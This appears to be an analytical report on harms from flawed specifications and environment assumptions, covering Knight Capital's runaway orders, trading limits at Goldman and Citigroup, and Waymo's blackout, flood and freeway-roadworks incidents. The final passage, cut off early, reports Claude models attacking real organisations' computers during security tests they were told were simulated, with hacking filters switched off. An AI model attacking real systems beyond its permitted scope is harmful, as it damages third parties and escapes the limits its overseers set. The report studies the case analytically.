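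The second reading is stronger. The SEC describes the counter as a feature of the Power Peg code, so moving it broke the function. Power Peg could no longer stop as its programmers had written it to do. The first reading works better for the flag, whose meaning changed while the code on the eighth server stayed the same.

This argument is also too broad, because almost any bug in a large program can be redescribed as a changed environment for some smaller piece of the program. On Ariane 5 it made sense to judge the inertial unit separately, because it had its own supplier and specification. Knight intended to delete Power Peg, so by 2012 nobody there was relying on a specification for it. The case is better classed as a coding and deployment fault, but staff could not diagnose it in time, and in that respect it resembles the harms that arise without a fault.

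### A limit that needs no diagnosis

The SEC charged Knight under its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar trading system. It was the first case under the rule, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty. The SEC had explained its reasons for the rule nearly three years earlier in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It gave the example of a malfunctioning algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people took two minutes to notice, the algorithm would already have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

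The rule therefore requires automatic checks before an order leaves the broker. The broker must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading, and its systems must reject any order that would exceed a limit. The systems must also reject orders whose price or size looks mistaken and orders that appear to be duplicates. The limits apply to orders entered, not just completed trades, because a fast program can send many orders before the first results come back. Sending an order and quickly cancelling it does not count as a check, according to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), because an exchange might execute the order first.

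A capital limit compares the money at risk with the maximum the firm has chosen. The result is the same whether the orders come from old code, a typing mistake or a sudden change in the market, so the limit works even if nobody knows about the flags or servers involved.

Knight had already set a limit of $2 million on the 33 Account's gross position, which adds purchases and short sales, but had not linked the limit to any control that could stop orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. The table shows the estimated effect of an automatic stop at various levels, assuming that the positions grew steadily over the 45 minutes and that the loss was proportional to them.

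| Limit on gross position | Time until trading stops | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million (Knight's figure) | 0.8 seconds | $0.14 million |
| $20 million | 8 seconds | $1.4 million |
| $200 million | 81 seconds | $14 million |
| $2 billion | 13.5 minutes | $138 million |
| No automatic stop | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The real positions did not grow so evenly, especially after staff removed the new code from the seven servers. But the estimate suggests that Knight could have set the limit a hundred times too high and still avoided about 97 percent of the loss.

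The SEC also pointed out that Knight did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a check needs no dollar figure, and it would catch a router buying 1,001 shares for a customer who asked for 1,000. It is tighter than a capital limit but covers only one kind of error.

Knight's existing safeguards were narrower. One limited an order's price to within 9.5 percent of the best price in the market, but it did not apply to orders that, like the 212, arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. In October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether others could also send mistaken orders. Its reviews of compliance with the rule mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked.

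### What a hard limit costs, and how people defeat it

A limit that ignores causes will also stop legitimate trading. On a busy day a customer's large but genuine order may look like a mistake, and the customer may miss the price while the broker investigates. If a limit counts purchases and sales alike, it can block a sale that would reduce the broker's risk. Firms that commented on the draft rule worried that brokers would reject orders that only looked like duplicates, and that shares would become harder to trade if brokers had to count every open order in full.

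The SEC accepted part of the second objection. Some traders place many orders and expect exchanges to fill only a few. Suppose a firm has $100 million of open orders and usually completes 5 percent of them. Counting the orders in full would breach a $50 million limit, although the firm expects to trade only $5 million. The rule lets brokers discount open orders if they keep checking that the discount is accurate. A broker may also raise a limit after the limit has stopped trading, if it follows its supervisory procedures and records the reasons.

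In trading, stopping is usually a tolerable fallback. A broker that stops sending orders loses business and may be left with positions it would like to sell, but it does not add to them. Ariane 5, by contrast, could not pause in flight when it lost its guidance. Losing some minutes of trading seems reasonable when the alternative, at Knight, was losing about $10 million a minute.

Firms can avoid these interruptions by setting limits so high that they rarely apply, but such limits offer little protection. Merrill Lynch allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 a day, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). A single order could equal about 63 days of normal trading. The SEC found that the firm's ineffective controls led to at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014.

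People can also switch off a working limit. On 20 August 2013, a configuration error at Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 options orders to exchanges, all priced at $1. Circuit breakers blocked outgoing messages once their rate passed a set level (SEC, 2015), but an employee lifted several of the blocks without identifying the problem. He believed he had the authority and nobody objected, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). Goldman faced a potential loss of $500 million, which fell to about $38 million after exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*.

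The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's banking supervisor, describes a more elaborate failure at Citigroup's London trading firm. On 2 May 2022, a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units, creating a basket worth $444 billion. The system produced 711 warnings in a window that showed 18 at a time. Most were "soft" blocks, which the trader could and did override. A "hard" block on the basket's total value, which the trader could not have overridden, would have stopped the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block for about nine years, but the London desk had none.

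Orders worth $196 billion reached the next system, where automatic controls suspended $163 billion of them. That system also generated 284 alerts about oversized orders. Unlike Knight, Citigroup had assigned people to watch for such alerts, but the usual team was on leave and the employee covering for it did not escalate the alerts. The covering desk searched the newswires to find out why European shares were moving, unaware that its own firm was selling. By the time the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the remaining orders, the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares.

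One of Citigroup's automatic controls paused trading in a stock if its price moved too far after an order arrived. In March 2020, when the Covid outbreak made markets volatile, staff widened the permitted move from 5 to 15 percent. They did not review the figure until after the 2022 incident. A hard limit can work without identifying what went wrong, but someone has to choose its value, and a value that suits one market may be too loose for the next. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, still finds firms that fail to reverse temporary increases in their limits. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* recommends checking any automatic controls that reverse such increases and regularly testing that hard blocks trigger.

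## Waymo in the San Francisco blackout: too many cars asking for help

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Many driverless taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, stopped at junctions to wait for advice from remote staff. A car that stops in a junction blocks the traffic behind it, and so many cars sent requests at once that the staff could not keep up.

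### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

A substation fire caused the outage. The utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) said the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). That was nearly a third of its customers in the city. eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025) reported that hundreds of traffic signals were disabled.

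Waymo (2026) gave its fullest account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", the commission's term for stops in which a car stands for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve it. The figure counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once, so reports of 1,500 stranded cars were wrong. It also includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so it does not show how many cars were waiting at dark signals.

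SFMTA, the city's transport agency, wrote *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments. The table combines times from that document with those from PG&E and Waymo.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | The outage begins |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
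| about 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power; 911 dispatchers start calling its emergency hotline |
| about 5 p.m. | Requests from the cars rise far above the usual level |
| 5:28 p.m. | Staff call the hotline about a Waymo that is blocking an ambulance |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about stopped cars |

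The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third held up a city transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warned that its staff had been too busy to record everything, and that it could not always separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

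According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie said he phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to take its cars off the roads, and that it complied. Waymo told the commission that it suspended service because of the conditions. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

### What the cars did at a dark signal

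Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Sometimes, though, the software sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits at the junction for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and they had worked during smaller outages.

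Remote assistants look at what a car's sensors show and send advice, which the software can reject, but they do not drive the car. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that assistants normally answer in seconds and that it plans staffing from forecasts of requests by city and time of day. Assistants may answer only the types of request they are certified for, so fewer than 70 might be available for any one type.

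Under the specification (S), the cars were therefore to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, ask for confirmation when in doubt and wait for the reply. This met the requirement (R), moving passengers without obstructing other people, as long as replies came quickly (W). On 20 December the cars followed S, but replies were slow, so W was false. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, Fortune reported.

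The Waymo case is a better example of harm without a fault than the Patriot or Knight Capital cases, although it relies largely on Waymo's description of its own design. If that design also required a car to clear the junction after a certain time without an answer, the cars that stayed put violated it. Waymo has described such a rule for a car that loses its connection, but not for one whose request is waiting in a queue.

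### Why a cautious rule can fail for a fleet

For a single car, waiting a few seconds for a second opinion does almost no harm and may prevent a crash. But the wait depends on how many other cars are asking, which a test of one car would not reveal.

Suppose a hypothetical company has 2,000 robotaxis and 50 remote staff. Each staff member can answer two requests a minute, so together they can handle 100. On a normal day, each car has a 3 percent chance of sending a request in any minute, so the fleet sends about 60 a minute. If the cars send requests independently, the total stays close to that average and should exceed 100 less than once in two years. A manager could reasonably conclude that 50 people are enough.

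Then the traffic lights go out across the city, and each car's chance of asking rises to 7.5 percent. A car that used to ask about every 33 minutes now asks about every 13, which would hardly look alarming in that car's records. But the fleet now sends 150 requests a minute, 50 more than the staff can answer:

requests waiting = (150 − 100) × minutes since the surge began

wait for a new request = requests waiting ÷ 100

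After 20 minutes, 1,000 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 10 minutes. If the power then returns and requests fall back to 60 a minute, the staff can reduce the queue by only 40 a minute, so they need another 25 minutes to clear it.

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 500 | 5 |
| 20 (the surge ends) | 1,000 | 10 |
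| 30 | 600 | 6 |
| 45 | 0 | 0 |

A 20-minute surge thus causes 45 minutes of delays. A similarly slow recovery may partly explain why the city's reports peaked after Waymo suspended service, though cars finishing trips or returning to depots were also still reaching dark signals.

A real queue would differ in two ways. A car already waiting may not send a second request, which would limit the queue to roughly the number of cars. But stopped cars cause congestion, and cars caught in it may then need help too. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who founded iRobot, pointed out that drivers can get around one stalled Waymo more easily than several.

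The staffing was adequate only if requests for help were rare and independent. The blackout made them frequent and simultaneous, because hundreds of cars with the same software met the same unusual condition. Ariane 5 lost both of its guidance units for a similar reason. In San Francisco, each extra Waymo could also lengthen the queue.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff would have to free these cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. From what he had seen elsewhere in the industry, Smith also suspected that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests for help could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone, though he called this speculation. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo later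 told city supervisors that it had created a triage system for operational problems, which makes Smith's suspicion more plausible.

### How much the mobile network contributed

Several experts at first suspected that the blackout had cut mobile service and left the cars unable to reach remote staff. Two days later, a Waymo spokesperson partly confirmed this, saying that the outage's "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*). In its statement the next day and its January filing, Waymo attributed the slow answers to the number of requests and did not repeat the point about connectivity.

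The number of requests was probably the main cause of the delays. Waymo says answers slowed at about 5 p.m., when requests surged, nearly four hours after the outage began. It also told Senator Markey that its cars can keep driving and find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. Many cars instead stayed in the junctions, as they would if they were connected and waiting for a reply. Neither point is conclusive, because mobile masts on backup batteries can fail hours after the mains supply does, and a car may be unable to pull over in a traffic jam. Lost connectivity contributed to some of the delays, but Waymo has not said how many.

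A worse disaster could cut the connection between the cars and remote staff. Koopman's main concern was an earthquake, which could damage mobile networks and block roads while thousands of robotaxis stood in the way of emergency crews. Waymo's fallback relied on remote staff, a mobile network, and streets clear enough for a car to pull over or a tow truck to reach it. The same event that causes the cars to need help could remove all of these.

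Smith also thinks engineering standards allow too weak a fallback. Under SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines levels of automated driving, a person must be ready to take over from a level 3 system when prompted. A level 4 system must reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, without human help. Smith wants the standard to set minimum requirements for that condition. If a car pauses in a lane of moving traffic where a human driver would not, he says, it arguably belongs at level 3, even with nobody in the driver's seat.

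### Whether Waymo could have acted sooner

Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Waymo maintains that its cars had no notable problems in the first hours. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo representatives also told the city's supervisors that PG&E's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic, and that the company didn't cancel trips immediately because it wanted riders to reach their destinations.

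The estimates are a reasonable excuse for some delay, since suspending service citywide for a brief power cut would strand passengers for little benefit. The concern for riders is less persuasive, because a company can stop accepting new passengers and still finish the trips under way. There were signs of trouble well before 5 p.m. The city received its first complaint about a stalled Waymo around 2:30 p.m., and Waymo's own facilities had lost power by about 3 p.m. With so many signals out, pausing new bookings at 3 p.m. would have been a sensible precaution, even though a few stopped cars did not prove that the remote staff would soon be overwhelmed. In November 2026, Waymo did pause its San Francisco service before forecast storms arrived, according to *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026).

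Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge" for its fleet. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at the federal road safety agency, disagreed, saying California loses power all the time. Smith and Matthew Wansley, a law professor, had called for emergency plans that allowed for lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff. There had also been a smaller warning on 8 June 2025. While the city's emergency centre was active, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response. The company addressed the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

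### What Waymo changed

By the end of January, Waymo had made two changes that deal directly with the queue. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The alert is a form of environment monitoring and uses data the company already had on 20 December. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they request fewer confirmations. In the invented example, preventing a third of the requests during the surge would be enough to stop the queue from growing.

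The second change gives up some caution. Waymo has not published how often remote assistants spot a danger that the car missed, so outsiders cannot tell how much safety the confirmations added. Remote assistants also make mistakes. Federal investigators found that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Asking for fewer confirmations during a blackout seems worth the lost caution for a car that handled thousands of dark junctions without trouble. But the car presumably has to receive the blackout marker over the network, so staff would need to send it before any masts fail.

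At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents. It would not say how many people it had added, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). It also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars. According to the Markey report, none of the seven companies questioned would disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles. Without knowing how often cars request help and how quickly staff can respond, nobody outside a company can estimate how large an emergency its fallback could handle.

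### What California required in 2026

Waymo first refused to tell the commission how many cars had stopped, calling the figures trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the total three weeks later. San Francisco, which cannot regulate robotaxis itself, asked the state to require emergency plans from each company, test them in joint exercises, and make the requirements stricter as fleets grow. Waymo saw no safety or reliability issue from the blackout that the commission's rulemaking needed to address.

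California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which grants permits for driverless cars, adopted new rules on 28 April. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must:

- answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds
- direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order
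- report vehicles that become immobilised
- meet training and qualification standards for remote staff.

The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, and the places and weather in which its cars operate.

The 30-second rule addresses the dispatcher's 53-minute call, but it covers calls from people, and the DMV's summary mentions no time limit for answering requests from the cars. An order to leave a zone will not help much if the cars there are still waiting for confirmation or if the streets are full. The power to limit fleet size addresses the cause more directly, because it would let the DMV keep a company from running more cars than it can help.

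The next large disruption came on 4 July 2026, when holiday traffic trapped many Waymos until their batteries ran out (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Again, one condition affected many cars at once, and this time the traffic also kept them from reaching a charger. Lurie then asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*). In August the commission approved an expansion of Waymo's service across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

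A state bill, SB 1246, was awaiting a vote in the Assembly that month. A California Legislature analysis describes a version that would give companies five minutes to move a car obstructing traffic, or 30 minutes if it needs field staff or a tow truck. In the invented example, ten minutes into the surge, the wait for an answer is already five minutes. To comply during a blackout, a company would need many more staff in reserve, or cars that can clear a junction without human help.

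## Waymo in floods and closed freeway lanes: hazards the cars did not stop for

Four months after the San Francisco blackout, when Waymo's cars waited at junctions they should have cleared, one of its cars failed to stop for a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas. On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain, the car slowed down but drove into the water, which washed it into Salado Creek. *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026) reports that the car was empty and nobody was injured. Floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo in the city earlier that month.

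### Detection and response in San Antonio

Waymo described the event in a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles, all able to drive with nobody inside. On a road with a 40 mph speed limit, the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed."

The car's software detected the water and classed it as possibly too deep to cross, but on faster roads it could slow the car without stopping it. Waymo estimated that all of the recalled vehicles had this defect, which points to the shared software and rules out a bad sensor on one car.

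The report gives no reason for the behaviour, but one possible reason is that a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and most water on roads is shallow. To use invented numbers, suppose that driving into impassable water does 100 times as much harm, on average, as stopping in a fast lane. Slowing and carrying on is then the better choice as long as fewer than 1 in 100 of the patches that the car flags are impassable. The figure might be 1 in 1,000 in ordinary rain but 1 in 5 in a flash flood, so the same rule could do well through months of wet weather and fail on the day of a flood.

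### Limits on weather and maps before a software fix

The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to keep its cars away from places, and off the road at times, with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The recall report describes this interim remedy as a change to the "approved scope of operation", another name for the operational design domain. The report mentions no change to what a car would do if it met deep water anyway.

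Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, when every affected car already had the restrictions. Waymo owns all the cars, so it had no customers to notify or dealers to involve. The recall mainly put the existing restrictions on public record and obliged the company to supply a proper remedy. Waymo's spokesperson spoke of "an area of improvement", according to Local News Matters (2026). In its reply of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied the remedy and required an amended report describing it.

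Nine days after that letter, a storm hit Atlanta, and an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road and got stuck, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026). Waymo said the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped", according to Quartz (2026), which could describe a car that stopped in time. But Waymo also said that one vehicle needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were held up for a while, according to AJC (2026), the city's main newspaper.

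One of the newspaper's videographers, Rachael Knudsen, was riding in a Waymo that evening and got stuck three times on what should have been a 20-minute trip. The car first tried to pull over for safety and chose a flooded church car park. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it later took the right-hand lane, although traffic was moving more easily through shallower water on the left. If her account is accurate, detection also failed, at least on the flooded road. She also said that a customer service agent twice had to reverse the car out. This seems to conflict with Waymo's statements that its remote staff advise the cars without driving them, unless the agent suggested a path and the car followed it.

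Waymo said the roads had flooded before the National Weather Service issued any flash flood alert. It added that such alerts are only one of its inputs, but the others evidently did not keep these cars out of the water either. The newspaper also asked how a car would respond to flooding from another cause, such as a burst water main, and got no answer. The basic weakness of the interim remedy is that a limit based on weather cannot anticipate a burst pipe, and once a car is facing the water, only its own response can help. Waymo then halted service in five cities, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

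Waymo began carrying passengers in San Antonio again in September. CultureMap's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that the company had adjusted its alerts to react quickly to heavy rain and updated its software to detect floodwater better and reroute the car. This is the closest thing to a public description of a final remedy, but it is unclear whether these changes are the remedy that NHTSA asked for. The defect in the recall was that a car could detect deep water on a 40 mph road and not stop, and it is also unclear whether that has been fixed. Better detection would have helped Knudsen, but the San Antonio car had already detected the flood.

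### Stopped in front of the water

San Francisco flooded on the morning of 18 November. Waymo had been tracking the storm for hours and had scaled back its operations, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). At about 10:20 a.m., one of the cars still running stopped on Oak Street, where water was spouting from manholes, and blocked one of the few lanes other drivers could still use, as Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*. Another car had spent an hour and a half crossing the city and pulled over about ten times. Its passenger could not reach Waymo's support staff and guessed that too many people were calling.

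Waymo paused the service shortly after 11 a.m. Another car was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* in The Machine Record, a registry of AI incidents. It is not clear whether that car had driven into water.

The Oak Street car did roughly what the San Antonio car should have done, but it still caused trouble because it had no suitable place to stop. Elsewhere in the city that morning, human drivers made the opposite mistake by not stopping, and firefighters rescued two people from cars stranded in floodwater.

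A company can avoid both outcomes by taking its cars off the road before the rain arrives. Waymo did this in San Francisco five days later, according to *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026). This works when forecasters can see the storm coming, which they apparently could not in Atlanta.

### Freeway roadworks in spring

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo began offering public rides on California's freeways in November 2025, after years of driving on them with no paying passengers. The following April, its cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing freeway ramps and drove past them into construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo acknowledged in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that these were planned works. The company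 restricted freeway driving until it had better ways to learn of closures and respond to them.

On 18 May, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. One passenger wrote that the car went through cones, swerved around trucks and sped away from the police (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

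Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. This time the remedy changed how the cars drive. The new software was supposed to recognise roadworks more reliably, rank them above other freeway hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks in advance and give remote staff more scope to help cars that had entered them. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and all the affected cars had the software by 29 June. KPRC AM 950's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) reported freeway service in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles at the end of July.

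### The California restriction and the November recalls

The fix did not prevent further incidents. Waymo counted eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November it updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars entered coned-off lanes near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and drove briefly onto the shoulder.

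Starting 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones with workers present, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The DMV's spokesperson stressed that this happened after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. Paoletto reported that Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets too, saying it wanted to "evaluate our performance".

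On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no software remedy yet and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. It knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The other recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. Cars stopped for police hand signals but did not stay stopped. Waymo had already deployed an update for this problem, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

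The DMV will lift its restriction when Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Paoletto adds that the company must prove its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Neither condition, as reported, includes a number, so an estimate of how much evidence would be convincing is useful.

Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four and a half days. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in *t* days, with nothing fixed, is

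e^(−8*t*/37)

This falls to 5 percent after about 14 days. If the whole fleet were driving on freeways, two weeks without an incident would therefore be fairly good evidence of some improvement. But the fleet is off the freeways, and Waymo plans to run freeway tests with a trained specialist in each car. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that the test cars drive a twentieth as much on freeways as the fleet did.

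| What Waymo wants to show | Quiet time needed, whole fleet | Quiet time needed, test cars |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents are rarer than in October | 14 days | 9 months |
| Incidents are ten times rarer | 4.6 months | 7.6 years |

Waymo can shorten these times greatly by deliberately sending test cars to roadworks and by simulating closures or staging them on a closed track. But the estimate is too generous in another way, because the incidents were not independent. Of the roughly 24 that Waymo reported over the year, 15 fell on three days, probably because cars with the same software misread the same kind of closure. The rate may not have been steady either. The autumn count starts on 1 October, about two months after riders returned to the freeways. If August and September passed without an incident, a long quiet period had already proved misleading once. The DMV would probably learn more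 from tests on a wide variety of closure layouts than from a large number of miles.

### Whether the cars did what their specification called for

In most of these incidents, a car drove somewhere it should not have, but they differ in where the software went wrong.

| Incident | Did the car detect the hazard? | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix freeways, April | No | Drove past the closure signs |
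| San Antonio flood, 20 April | Yes | Slowed and drove in |
| Bay Area freeway, 18 May | Perhaps, in some cases | Drove between the cones |
| Atlanta flood, 20 May (Knudsen's second stop) | Apparently not | Drove in at normal speed |
| San Francisco flood, 18 November | Apparently | Stopped in a passable lane |

The San Antonio incident comes closest to a harm caused by correct execution. If the specification (S) was to slow down for suspect water on faster roads, the car followed it. The environment assumption (W), that such water is nearly always shallow enough to cross slowly, was false on 20 April. This reading depends on the behaviour having been intended, or at least confirmed in testing, which Waymo has not said. If Waymo's policy was instead for cars to stop, the software failed to follow it, and the case would be an ordinary violation of the specification.

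The Phoenix incidents do not belong in this category. Waymo's policy surely forbids driving into closed lanes, and the cars entered them because they failed to recognise the signs. The May incidents are partly similar, but the misplaced priority is harder to classify. Developers presumably wanted the cars to avoid hazards on the freeway, and a car that swerves away from a hazard into a coned-off lane may be applying that priority faithfully. An outsider would need to see the policy to decide.

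An earlier recall raises the same difficulty. Waymos that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while its lights were still flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes this defect and then immediately describes a feature it designed to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles. If that feature made the cars move, they were meeting one of Waymo's requirements at the expense of another.

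Both hazards were foreseeable, which weakens the case that the failures came from a changed environment, especially on the freeways. Roadworks are routine on freeways, and the Phoenix closures were planned in advance. An assumption that mapped lanes are open will be false somewhere almost every night, so it could fail without any change in the environment. The Mars Polar Lander, whose software relied on an assumption that was wrong before launch, is a better comparison than Ariane 5. Deep floods are rarer, but a company that starts service in San Antonio can expect them, and a car had been stranded there only weeks before.

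The recall reports call all of this a "defect", but that does not establish whether the cars departed from their specification. The form has one heading for every kind of safety defect, and Waymo filled it in by describing a behaviour. A car that follows an inadequate specification perfectly can have a defect in this sense. Under the finer categories of ISO 21448, the carmakers' standard for hazards without a malfunction, the San Antonio response would count as an insufficient specification (if Waymo intended it) and the failure to read the signs in Phoenix as insufficient performance.

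### Limits on where the cars may drive

Waymo called the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" and said that its data confirm that its cars make roads safer. According to Rivers, the company says they are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. This company figure is an average dominated by ordinary driving, so it is weak evidence of how the cars handle a flooded road or a line of cones. It still matters for judging restrictions, because if it is even roughly right, people who drive themselves when Waymo pauses its service may be taking a greater risk than the one the pause removes. Restricting service only in the dangerous conditions is then better than restricting it more broadly, provided that the company can tell when those conditions are present.

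Waymo can ban its cars from freeways without forecasting a hazard or diagnosing why the cars misread cones, because the map shows which roads are freeways. Similarly, Knight could have set a capital limit without knowing about the old code. Limits based on flood risk are weaker because somebody has to predict the flood, and in Atlanta the flooding came before Waymo had predicted it.

The two kinds of restriction also differ in who can lift them. The federal recalls began with decisions by Waymo's Safety Board, and as far as the June report shows, Waymo itself decided when its fix was good enough to return to the freeways. In California, the DMV has had the authority to make that decision since 11 November.

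## Claude in security tests wrongly connected to the internet

In four incidents in 2026, Claude models attacked the computers of real organisations during security tests that their developer, the American company Anthropic, had told them were simulations. Unlike Waymo's cars, which had to judge the road from their sensors and maps, these models started with a false written description of their surroundings. Anthropic at first mainly blamed the set-up of the tests. Six weeks later, after experiments on its Claude models, it also blamed the way they had reasoned about the evidence.

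### The tests and the four incidents

In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, the organisers hide secret data, the "flag", on a target machine, and the player has to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic gives its models these exercises before release to find out how well they can hack. It switches off the filters that stop its released models from hacking, because they would block the exercise too. Testing a model without these filters is safe only if the model cannot reach anything outside the exercise.

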